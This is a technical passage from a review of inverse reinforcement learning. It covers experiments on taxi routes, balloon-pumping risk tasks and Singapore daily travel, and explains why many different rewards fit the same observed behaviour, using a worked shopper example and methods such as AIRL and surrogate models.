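In the first large test of maximum entropy IRL on people, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the records to a map of over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403.

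The reward had 22 features. Most were miles of road, grouped by type (from interstate to local road), speed and number of lanes. The others were numbers of turns, grouped by direction (straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right). All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. The researchers converted the weights to seconds by setting the weight of an interstate mile to the time it takes to drive at 65 miles per hour, about 55 seconds. Each converted weight is a ratio, like the price of a minute in dollars, so the unknown scale cancels out. One learned weight was a penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counted against routes made up of many short roads.

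In the test, each model received the start and end of a trip and had to supply the route.

| Model | Share of distance matching the real route | Trips matching for at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (real routes must clearly beat the alternatives) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

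The model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the distance travelled. Rawat and Rust describe this figure as the share of paths predicted correctly, but only about half of the predicted routes were nearly the same as the real ones. The learned weights improved on the assumption that drivers just want the fastest route, which accounted for 72 per cent of the distance.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports, and this time fitted the model to 80 per cent of the trips. It matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, though some of the improvement may come from fitting to a larger share of the data. They also compared it with a form of behaviour cloning, a table of what drivers did at the same intersection on the way to similar destinations. The reward model, whose weights are readable, was more accurate than the best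 version of this table. It predicted 93.2 per cent of individual turns, compared with 85.8 per cent for the table. The gap was wider on whole routes, where the table matched only 62.5 per cent of the distance. A reward for types of road can draw on every trip in the city, whereas the table has few records for most combinations of intersection and destination.

### Overlapping and missing features

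A model can predict accurately even when its individual weights mean little. The companion paper describes an example route with 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 of major streets and 0.3 of local streets. Sorted by speed, the same route has 4.0 miles above 55 miles per hour, 1.1 in the next band and 0.5 in the one below. Both lists add up to 5.6 miles, because every mile of road has both a type and a speed. So if an analyst raised the weight on every road type by 10 seconds a mile and lowered the weight on every speed band by the same amount, each route's total would stay the same, and so would every prediction. The weight on a highway mile therefore has no definite value in such a model. The data can determine the difference in weight between a highway mile and a local mile at the same speed, but only if drivers have faced enough roads on which type and speed do not go together.

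The toll example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that every fast route charges 2 dollars for each 10 minutes it saves, and that drivers take it 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 0.4, so we can infer only that ten times the weight on minutes minus twice the weight on dollars is 0.4. Weights of 0.1 on minutes and 0.3 on dollars satisfy this and make a minute worth 33 cents, but weights of 0.05 on both also satisfy it and make a minute worth a dollar.

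Leaving out a feature causes a different kind of error, because the remaining weights absorb its effect. Suppose the toll road in the original example is also less stressful, and drivers value this at 0.5 per trip. The 2-dollar toll then offsets a benefit of 1.5 rather than 1, so the weight on a dollar is 0.75 and a minute is worth about 13 cents. An analyst who had not measured stress would still report 20 cents. Her predictions would be accurate as long as toll roads remained less stressful, but would fail if the city put a toll on a stressful road.

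Ziebart and colleagues knew that their list of features was incomplete. They asked the taxi drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. Accidents and construction rated highest, at about 4.5 and 4.4, followed by the time of day and sporting events, both at about 4.3. Weather came last at 3.6. The traffic reports covered accidents, congestion and closures, but the model had no feature for sporting events or weather. To allow for missing features, the researchers gave every road segment its own term in the reward. This can help prediction, but a low reward for a street shows only that drivers avoid it, not why. The researchers also penalised large weights to keep the model from overfitting the observed routes, so a small weight may reflect the penalty rather than the drivers' indifference.

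Pooling can also mislead, because a single set of weights for 25 taxi drivers may describe an average that fits none of them. When the researchers asked 21 college students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no more than eight favoured the same route under any conditions.

### Students inflating balloons

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) aimed mainly at interpretation in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They state that the model they wanted was "the best one providing the most reasonable explanation of data", not the most accurate one. Their participants, 23 university students in Beijing, played 30 rounds of a standard psychological test of risk taking. Each pump of an on-screen balloon earns 10 points, and the player can stop at any time and keep the points. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses that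 round's points. The bursting point is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 128, so the best plan is to stop after 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29.

The researchers divided the students at the median into a risk-prone group, who averaged 39 pumps, and a risk-averse group, who averaged 18. They then fitted a maximum entropy reward with 11 features to each group. Two features were the number of pumps so far in the round and how often the player had been at that number before. The other nine recorded whether earlier rounds had ended there, through a burst or a decision to stop. Across all students, the number of previous visits had a high weight. The risk-prone group had a higher weight than the risk-averse group on the current number of pumps, and lower weights on previous visits, on a burst at the same point in the last round and on the average end point. Liu and colleagues conclude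 that risk-prone people decide by the current number of pumps, while risk-averse people rely more on what happened before.

This is a clear psychological account, but its two most important features, the number of pumps and the number of previous visits, overlap. Every player passes the fifth pump in almost every round and few reach the fiftieth, so the number of previous visits falls as the number of pumps rises. A model can use either feature to represent much the same behaviour, so a higher weight on one and a lower weight on the other could result from substituting one for the other.

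The problem of scale also affects comparisons of weights between groups. The model predicted the risk-prone group better, with an average log-likelihood of −0.89 on held-out data against −1.4 for the risk-averse group (closer to zero is better). If the risk-prone students chose less erratically, all their weights would be larger in size even if both groups had identical preferences. Scale alone cannot explain why some weights were higher and others lower, but it can distort the size of every difference. Comparing ratios of weights within each group would have been safer.

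Liu and colleagues also used the 2008 algorithm, which gives too little weight to bad luck, even though the balloons burst at random. The feature weights may therefore partly compensate for a taste for risk built into the formula that the students didn't have.

The choice of features sets the most basic limit on the interpretation. The researchers hypothesised that a player's history shapes the reward and chose features to represent that history, so their results could show which parts of it mattered most but could reveal little about other kinds of explanation. Even the weight on the current number of pumps is ambiguous. The number rises with both the points at stake and the risk that the balloon will burst, so a high weight could reflect greed, a response to danger or a habit of counting to a favourite number. The researchers left comparisons with other machine-learning models to future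 work, so we cannot tell from their study how much accuracy, if any, they sacrificed for their explanation, or whether different features would have produced an equally reasonable one.

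## Why a perfect prediction does not settle the reward

Observing a person for longer would not show which of several well-fitting rewards is their own. Even if an observer knew the exact probability of every action in every situation, infinitely many rewards would produce those probabilities, including one that can be found without any inference.

### A reward that only restates the behaviour

The logarithm recipe that Rawat and Rust give produces the log-policy reward, r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s), for any policy π that gives every action some chance. To find the behaviour that follows from this reward, guess that the soft value V is zero in every state. The future then adds nothing to any action, so Q(s, a) = log π(a | s), and the soft Bellman equation gives

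$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\log \pi(a\mid s)}=\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$$

The result matches the guess, so the guess solves the equation, and when γ is below 1 there is no other solution. The resulting policy is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) = π(a | s), which is exactly the observed behaviour.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* calls this a pseudo-reward. It predicts the recorded actions as well as any model can, but it is only a cloned policy written on a logarithmic scale. A reward of −0.28 for going to the shop means only that the person goes 76 per cent of the time. Someone with this reward would also have no reason to look ahead, since every state she could reach has the same value.

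### A trip to the shop

Suppose a person at home can stay in, with a reward of 0, or go to a shop, with a reward of −1 for the trouble. At the shop she can buy what she came for (reward 2) or leave without it (reward 0). Staying in, buying and leaving the shop each end the episode, with no further reward. Rewards are not discounted, and she chooses by the softmax rule with the noise set to 1.

The soft value of being at the shop is log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.127. Going is therefore worth −1 + 2.127 = 1.127 to her and staying is worth 0, so she goes with probability e^1.127 / (e^1.127 + 1) ≈ 75.5 per cent. Once there, she buys 88.1 per cent of the time. The log-policy reward follows from these probabilities.

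| Action | True reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | log 0.245 = −1.408 |
| Go | −1 | log 0.755 = −0.281 |
| Buy | 2 | log 0.881 = −0.127 |
| Leave | 0 | log 0.119 = −2.127 |

Now suppose half of all trips fail and end with nothing, perhaps because the shop is often shut. Under the true reward, going is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.127 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.063, so she goes about 52 per cent of the time. Under the log-policy reward, being at the shop has a soft value of log(0.881 + 0.119) = 0, the same as a failed trip. Going is therefore still worth −0.281 and staying −1.408, so the predicted probability that she goes remains 75.5 per cent.

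The two rewards fitted equally well while the shop was open, and no further observation from that period could have distinguished them. Their predictions differ once the shop is closed because the log-policy reward for going includes the expected pleasure of shopping, and a person with this reward gets it for making the trip even if she finds the door locked. Its value of −0.281 is the true reward of −1, plus the shop's value of 2.127, minus the value of being at home, 1.408.

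### The full family of equivalent rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that produces a given softmax policy. Under the softmax rule, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

An observer who knew V could calculate the reward from this formula, but Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For each choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward that has V as its soft values and π as its policy. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward.

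Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains undetermined. In the shopper's case, there are four rewards but only two independent probabilities.

Any two rewards in the family differ by reward shaping:

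$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The person gains the potential of each state she enters and loses that of each state she leaves. Over a whole sequence these gains and losses cancel, except for the potential of her starting state, which she cannot change, so her ranking of plans stays the same.

The shop example is consistent with the 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. As Cao and colleagues explain, that result concerns a bonus that depends on the state the person actually reaches. A reward r(s, a) contains only the average of that bonus under one set of transition probabilities, and this average no longer applies once those probabilities change. If the shopper had received her bonus only when she got into the shop, the average bonus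 would have halved and the prediction would have been the correct 52 per cent. An analyst can't make that correction without knowing how much of the reward is a bonus for arriving, although adversarial IRL tries to learn that bonus separately from the rest of the reward.

The value of being at the shop is the free number that matters for the shopper. The table shows four choices of this value, with the reward for staying in held at 0.

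| Value of being at the shop | Go | Buy | Leave | Predicted share going when half of trips fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | −0.13 | −2.13 | 75.5% |
| 1.13 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 64% |
| 2.13 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 52% |
| 4 | −2.87 | 3.87 | 1.87 | 29% |

The top row is the log-policy reward with 1.408 added to both options at home, which does not affect her choice. It describes someone who enjoys the outing and finds the shopping a slight chore. The third row describes a woman who wants the goods, and the bottom row describes one who hates the journey but likes being in the shop even if she buys nothing. Each reward explains the old behaviour perfectly. After the change, the log-odds of going are 1.127 minus half the value of being at the shop, so depending on that value, the predicted probability of going can be anything between 0 and 1, even when her old behaviour is known exactly.

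The softmax assumption already makes the problem easier. If she always took the best action, her choices would not reveal even the differences in value between her options. A reward of zero for everything would also fit her choices, because it makes every action equally good.

### Assuming one reward in each state

Economists usually choose a single reward from the family by assuming the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this action the anchor action. For the shopper, the anchors can be staying at home and leaving the shop, each with a reward of 0. She leaves the shop 11.9 per cent of the time, so the value of being there must be 0 − log 0.119 = 2.127. The formula then gives 2 for buying and −1 for going to the shop, which are her true rewards.

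The method succeeds here because the anchors are right. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". Suppose the shopper is instead the woman in the second row, who doesn't mind the trip but hates leaving empty-handed. She behaves the same way, so the analyst reports the same rewards and forecasts that she will go 52 per cent of the time, when the correct figure is 64. The fit doesn't reveal the error, because an anchored model can reproduce any policy.

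Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how a wrong anchor can distort a model of firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers often anchor such a model by assuming that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it closes. If it does get something, that expected payment is part of its reason for entering. A model that omits the payment can explain the number of entrants only by underestimating the cost of entry, sometimes putting it below zero. Its forecast of the effect of an entry subsidy may then even have the wrong sign. In shipping, where demolition prices are recorded, the value of the scrapped asset varies dramatically with market conditions.

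The same paper tests an anchor against data. An earlier model of American farmland assumed that some of the costs of switching land between uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of fields, which they treated as a measure of V, the quantity that choices leave undetermined. With these prices, they rejected the assumption of zero costs. Such evidence is rare because many states, such as a commuter's being at the office with a bicycle, are not bought and sold.

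An analyst who does not know any single reward may know an average. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy is enough to settle the reward. The analyst could, for instance, measure that average in a separate data set where rewards are visible. Sometimes the analyst can plausibly assume a particular reward instead. In the study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who quits a serial gets zero reward from then on. That is reasonable if readers who quit do much the same thing afterwards, and less so if some move on to a better serial.

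### Restricting the form of the reward

A formula for the reward can also rule out most potentials. If the shopper's reward has only a weight on trips and a weight on goods bought, staying at home and leaving the shop have a reward of zero, and two probabilities are enough to find the two weights. A short list of features can therefore remove the ambiguity without the analyst noticing that there was any. Adding a third feature, for being in the shop, brings the ambiguity back, because two probabilities are not enough to find three weights.

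In the economic models that Kalouptsidi and colleagues examine, a firm's payoff has a fixed part, such as the cost of entry, and a part that varies with market conditions outside its control. With enough variation in those conditions, the data determine how the payoff responds to them but do not determine the fixed part. A forecast of how firms would react to more volatile demand can then be reliable, although in general it is not safe to forecast behavior after a change in transition probabilities. The forecast still depends on the assumed payoff formula being correct. If the formula has fewer free parameters than the policy, it may fail to fit the data, so there is some chance of detecting that it is wrong.

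### Watching behaviour in two environments

A researcher can avoid assuming part of the reward by observing the same person before and after a change. When every trip succeeds, the shopper's log-odds of going are 1.127, which equals the reward for going (relative to staying) plus the value of the shop. When half of trips fail, her log-odds are 0.063, which equals the same reward plus half the value of the shop. Solving the two equations gives a shop value of 2.127 and a reward of −1 for going, and the rewards for buying and leaving follow from these.

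Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Let the two environments have transition probabilities p and q and discount factors γ and δ. Observing both policies determines the reward up to an added constant if the equation

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')=\Psi(s)-\delta\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')$$

holds for all states and actions only when Φ or Ψ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward, that reward is consistent with everything the researcher saw, and the two environments can't rule it out.

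Environments that differ only slightly technically satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. When half of trips fail, an error of one percentage point in the new share of trips changes the estimated value of the shop by about 0.08. When only one trip in twenty fails, the share falls only from 75.5 to 73.5 per cent, and the same error changes the estimate by about 1. Rawat and Rust mention a result from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, the recovered reward carries over to new environments even when the data do not fully determine it.

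Comparing environments works only if the reward is the same in both, and it may not be, as Oliveira and colleagues showed with a cooking game. The person must also know that the environment has changed. If the shopper has not yet learned that the shop is often shut, she will keep going 75.5 per cent of the time. The analyst will calculate that the shop is worth nothing to her and conclude that she goes because she likes the walk.

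### Comparing people who look different distances ahead

Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers two people with the same reward, in the same environment, who discount the future differently. A shopper who counted later rewards at half their value would go 52 per cent of the time, just as if half of her trips failed, so comparing her with a patient shopper gives the same two equations. The researcher needs to know how much each shopper discounts. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factors as well as the rewards.

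A deadline can have a similar effect for one person, because she has less future to consider as it approaches. Cao and colleagues show that the changes in her policy determine her reward up to a constant if the reward does not vary over time, the researcher knows what the final state is worth to her, and her actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states. Comparing patient and impatient people is harder to defend, because they may well want different things, and any such difference would affect the estimated reward.

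### Keeping every reward that fits

Some recent work keeps the whole set of compatible rewards, called the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct one from several people who all act imperfectly. They do not use the softmax rule. For each person i, the researcher declares a limit εᵢ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The feasible set is then

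$$\Big\{\, r:\ \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_i)\le \varepsilon_i \ \text{ for every person } i \,\Big\}$$

where J_r(π) is the average discounted reward that policy π earns under r. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, since otherwise an analyst could satisfy any limit by shrinking them all.

Each new person adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow. It is certain to shrink if the newcomer's limit, εᵢ, is smaller than the share of time they spend on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. This is because someone who behaves nearly optimally would not spend much time on worthless actions. Kim and colleagues also prove that imperfect people can narrow the set almost as far as an optimal person would, if their behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

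A reward that is the same for every action always remains in the set, because no choice falls short under it, so the researcher needs a further rule to exclude such rewards. Lazzati and Metelli, whose work Kim and colleagues cite, select the centre of the set, but a reward in the centre is no more likely to be the person's own. The limits are a bigger difficulty in explaining human decisions, because the researcher must specify at the start how far people fall short of what they want, and that is usually one of the things we hope to learn. Kim and colleagues tested their method on small grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model, where such limits are easier to supply.

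### Predictions that hold across the whole set

A large set of rewards is hard to interpret, but a forecast based on it can be a simple range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) let the researcher choose a few mild restrictions and a question, such as how a subsidy affects average welfare. A computer then searches the compatible rewards for the lowest and highest answers. Under modest conditions, every value in between is also possible, so these two answers define the full range.

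We might assume only that the shopper does not enjoy the trip itself and does not enjoy leaving empty-handed. The first assumption means that the shop is worth at least 1.127 to her, and the second that it is worth at most 2.127. When half of trips fail, she will therefore go between 52 and 64 per cent of the time. The assumptions rule out the 75.5 per cent predicted from the log-policy reward and show that she will go less often than before, but they do not determine how much she dislikes the journey.

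Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues applied the method to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout of subsidies for exporting firms. That study found that subsidies tied to export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, as long as the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without this assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could be best. A policymaker can therefore use the ranges to see which fact about firms to check before choosing a subsidy.

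### Whether it matters

A researcher doesn't need the true reward if every compatible reward gives the same answer to the question at hand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed when this happens. Whatever the transition probabilities are, all compatible rewards give the same answer about the effect of adding prespecified amounts to the rewards, or of removing an action while leaving everything else unchanged.

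Suppose the shopper gets a voucher that adds 1 to the reward for going. Her log-odds rise from 1.127 to 2.127 under every reward in the family, so she goes 89 per cent of the time. Or suppose the shop has sold out and she can only leave. Under the true reward, going is worth −1 and staying 0. Under the log-policy reward, going is worth −0.281 − 2.127 = −2.408 and staying −1.408. Going is worth 1 less than staying under both rewards, so both predict that she goes 27 per cent of the time.

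Rewards that predict the same choices can give opposite predictions when a reward is changed by a percentage. If the researcher halves the reward for going, the true reward rises from −1 to −0.5 and the predicted share of trips rises to 84 per cent. In the top row of the earlier table, where the trip is a pleasure, halving its reward lowers the share to 64 per cent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar disagreement in the farmland data. The model with the assumed zeros and the one that used land prices gave the same estimate of the long-run response of land use to crop returns. But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting crops, as a tax on fertiliser would, the two models predicted responses in opposite directions.

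Predictions from an inferred reward are also generally unsafe when transition probabilities change, and many of the questions people use IRL to answer involve such changes. If the commuter's employer lets her leave at three, her chance of a wet ride home changes, so a forecast of what she will do depends on which of the compatible rewards the analyst has chosen.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that the log-policy reward also gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. The shopper earns 1 more by going and buying than by staying, under both the true reward (−1 + 2 against 0) and the log-policy reward (−0.408 against −1.408). An analyst can use this result to estimate what a person would lose if an option were removed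 from a menu.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show, however, that two rewards can predict the same behaviour after a change but imply different effects on welfare. If all the shopper's rewards double, both the true reward and the log-policy reward predict that she goes 88 per cent of the time. But her soft value at home rises by 0.74 under the true reward and falls by 0.67 under the log-policy reward, so only the true reward implies that the change is good for her.

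The reply therefore works for a researcher who wants only a forecast and asks one of the safe questions, but not for someone who wants an explanation. Where all compatible rewards give the same forecast, the log-policy reward forecasts as well as the true one, so a correct forecast is no evidence of what the person wants. A researcher who correctly predicts the effect of the voucher has learned something about how the shopper responds to incentives, but not whether she goes for the goods or for the walk. Shutting the shop on half of her visits could reveal which, because the compatible rewards give different forecasts for that change.

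## Explaining a neural network reward after training

A weighted sum of named features is easy to read, but it assumes that the effect of each feature does not depend on the others. Even the commuter's preferences do not fit this form. A dry bicycle ride is worth 1 to her, and a bus ride is worth 0 in any weather. If cycling adds 1 and rain adds nothing, a wet bicycle ride should also be worth 1, but to her it is worth −5. An analyst can fix this by adding a feature for cycling in the rain, but only after thinking of it. With 18 measurements of a situation, 153 pairs and 816 groups of three might interact like this.

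A neural network can learn such combinations from the data. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum in maximum entropy IRL with a network. The linear method corrects its weights by comparing feature totals. The deep method compares how often people took each action in each state, N_obs, with how often the model takes it, N_model:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_{s,a}\big[N_{\text{obs}}(s,a)-N_{\text{model}}(s,a)\big]\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta}$$

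The derivative gives the effect of each weight on the reward for that state and action, so the correction tends to raise the reward wherever people went more often than the model predicted. For a linear reward, the derivative is the list of features, and the rule reduces to matching feature counts. The deep method did about as well as the best existing methods on a public benchmark, and beat them on a new one in which the true reward combined features in complicated ways. On a regular grid map, it could also learn spatial features, so nobody had to design them.

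The weights of a trained reward network cannot be read as an explanation of people's decisions. A network with 18 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units is small by current standards, yet it has 1,697 weights, and none of them is the value of a minute or a dollar. A different list of weights can also produce the same reward, because the units within a layer can be reordered along with their connections. Researchers therefore have to explain what the network computes, either by fitting a simpler model to it or by studying the rewards it assigns to particular people's behaviour.

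### Learning a reward by telling real behaviour from generated

The 2015 method requires calculating how often the model would visit each state, which means solving the soft Bellman equation again after each correction. This is feasible only in small environments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL) for larger ones. Researchers have since adapted it to taxi routes in Shanghai and to daily travel in Singapore.

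AIRL trains two models in turn. The generator is a policy that produces sequences of behaviour. The discriminator receives a single step, real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the generator's own probability of taking the action, which the computer already knows, and f is a learned function. Each round of training has three steps:

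1. The generator produces a batch of sequences.
2. The discriminator adjusts f to separate these from the real ones, by ordinary logistic regression.
3. The generator adjusts its policy to earn more of the quantity log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π.

The shopper from the previous section goes to the shop 75.5 per cent of the time. If the generator starts by going half the time, then in an equal mixture of real and generated steps from home, 0.755 / (0.755 + 0.5), or about 60 per cent, of the trips to the shop are real. The discriminator outputs this share if e^f is 0.755. The generator then receives a reward of log(0.755 / 0.5) ≈ 0.41 for going and log(0.245 / 0.5) ≈ −0.71 for staying, so it learns to go more often. Once it also goes 75.5 per cent of the time, both rewards are zero and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

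Fu and colleagues prove that this is the general outcome. When the generator matches the real behaviour, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every step. Setting D to ½ gives

$$e^{f}=\pi(a\mid s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The ideal output f is therefore the log-policy reward, which describes the person's behaviour but not necessarily what they want. Fu and colleagues confirm that this basic version is efficient for imitation. But in some of their experiments with a changed environment, its reward only encouraged the agent to repeat its old actions.

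### Separating the reward from the value of what follows

To recover something more useful, Fu and colleagues build f from two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The term g is meant to represent the immediate reward. The other two terms have the form of reward shaping and are meant to account for the value of the states that the person enters and leaves. For the shopper's trip, f is −0.281, and in the correct split g is −1 and h is the soft value of each place. But g = −0.281 with h = 0 everywhere gives the same total. The discriminator receives only the total, so its accuracy can't show which split is correct.

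Fu and colleagues solve this by letting g depend only on the current state and not on the action. They prove that g then equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value plus a constant, under four conditions:

- the true reward also depends only on the state;
- each action has a certain outcome;
- all states are linked, meaning that some state can lead to either of them in one step, or that a chain of such links connects them;
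- training reaches the ideal discriminator.

The links matter because the proof compares moves from the same state. If a person in state s can move to either of two states, g(s) and h(s) are the same for both moves, so any difference in f comes from the difference in h between the destinations. A chain of links therefore determines h everywhere up to a constant, and subtracting the h terms from f gives g.

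econirl's *AIRL*, the documentation for a software package that estimates such models, warns that the guarantee disappears if g may depend on the action. A state-only g has its own problem, because it cannot represent a preference that really does concern the action. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise states the result only for rewards that depend on the state. In a travel diary the restriction may be mild, since the diary can record "travelling" and "at work" as states. The nuisance of setting out, however, belongs to the change from one to the other.

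Fu and colleagues tested the split on simulated agents whose rewards they knew. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, a state-only g recovered the true reward. A g that could also depend on the action recovered a shaped version, and an agent trained on this shaped reward did only slightly better than chance when the researchers changed the transitions. They also learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward found a new way to move, turning round and crawling with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied from the original robot and 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward.

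Even when every condition holds, a nearly perfect policy does not guarantee a nearly perfect reward. econirl reports a simulation with 24,000 observations, designed to meet the requirement of a state-only reward. The learned policy differed from the true one by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reward had a normalised error of about 10 per cent, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

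### A day in Singapore

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews research on how people choose routes and daily activities. One study it covers used Singapore travel-survey data and aimed to interpret deep IRL as well as predict with it. Its researchers thought earlier work had focused on accuracy and paid little attention to the mechanisms behind people's decisions.

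The data covered 21,936 people, with each day divided into 96 15-minute steps. Steps this short make high one-step accuracy easy to achieve. Someone who changes activity eight times in a day continues the same activity in the other 88 steps, so a model that always predicts "no change" is right 92 per cent of the time. The researchers instead measured rollout accuracy, which compares whole generated days with real ones and equals 1 for a perfect match.

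| Model | Rollout accuracy |
|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.603 |
| Logit | 0.749 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.773 |
| Deep IRL | 0.804 |

A Markov chain chooses each activity using only how often one activity follows another. The logit applies the softmax rule to a weighted sum of features, so a person can read its weights. Deep IRL was the most accurate of the four, but its policy and reward were neural networks. The researchers interpreted the policy by training a readable model to imitate it, and the reward by examining the values it assigned to people's days.

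### A readable copy of the policy

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, and training it is often called distillation. In the Singapore study, the researchers trained a logit as the surrogate, using the probabilities that the deep policy gave to each action. It reached an accuracy of 0.775, compared with 0.750 for a logit trained only on people's recorded choices. The surrogate closed nearly half of the gap between the ordinary logit and deep IRL, and its weights are as easy to read as the ordinary logit's.

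A surrogate logit learns more from a model of people than from the people themselves, partly because probabilities contain more information than single choices. If the policy gives someone a 60 per cent chance of staying at work and a 40 per cent chance of leaving, the surrogate is trained on both numbers, whereas the survey records only what the person did that day.

This advantage should shrink as the data grow, because in a large enough sample about 60 per cent of similar people will stay and 40 per cent will leave. The Singapore survey has about 2.1 million steps, though steps from the same person's day are far from independent. Some of the gain may instead come from differences between the deep policy and the recorded choices. For example, AIRL trains its policy on sequences the policy itself generated, which could make the surrogate better at producing whole days. If so, the surrogate's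 weights partly reflect how the researchers trained the deep model.

The surrogate is also 0.029 less accurate than the model it is meant to explain. This gap is unlikely to be spread evenly across decisions, because a logit fails where features combine in ways that its weighted sum cannot represent, and those are the cases that justify using a neural network. The surrogate's weights give a good account of the simpler part of the policy. Accuracy on real days also does not show how closely the surrogate matches the deep policy, since two models can score about the same while making different mistakes. A direct test would compare the surrogate's probabilities with the deep policy's, separately for each type of person and time of day.

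Even a perfect surrogate would describe the policy and not the reward, as the commuter's choices on dry mornings show. Under the soft Bellman equation, if p is the chance of rain at five o'clock, her log-odds of cycling in are

$$1+0.9\,\big[(1-p)\times 1-p\times 3.69\big]\approx 1.9-4.2\,p$$

A logit with an intercept of 1.9 and a weight of −4.2 on the forecast therefore reproduces her policy exactly. The weight is the difference in value between a wet evening and a dry one, reduced by her discounting, and it also depends on her being able to leave the bicycle at the office. If the office stopped allowing this, the weight would change even though her preferences had not, so it does not measure how much she dislikes rain. Tran and colleagues make the same point about the Singapore surrogate, which describes the learned policy and "not necessarily true utility".

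The researchers estimated margins of error for the surrogate logit's results by bootstrapping, which means refitting a model to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much its weights vary. They refitted only the surrogate and kept the deep model fixed. The margins therefore show how precisely the surrogate imitates the policy of that one deep model. They don't account for the possibility that a different sample of Singaporeans, or a different random start to the training, might have produced a different policy.

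The omitted variation could be large. Suppose that refitting the surrogate makes a weight vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that retraining the deep model would add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.10. The full standard deviation is √(0.02² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.102, five times the reported one. A weight of 0.08 would look clearly different from zero under the reported standard deviation but not under the full one. Retraining a deep model hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, but even a few runs would give some idea of how much the weight varies.

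### Rewards through the day

To interpret the reward network, the researchers calculated the reward it gave to each step of a person's day. The resulting list of 96 numbers is a reward trace. The researchers clustered these traces and found four types of day.

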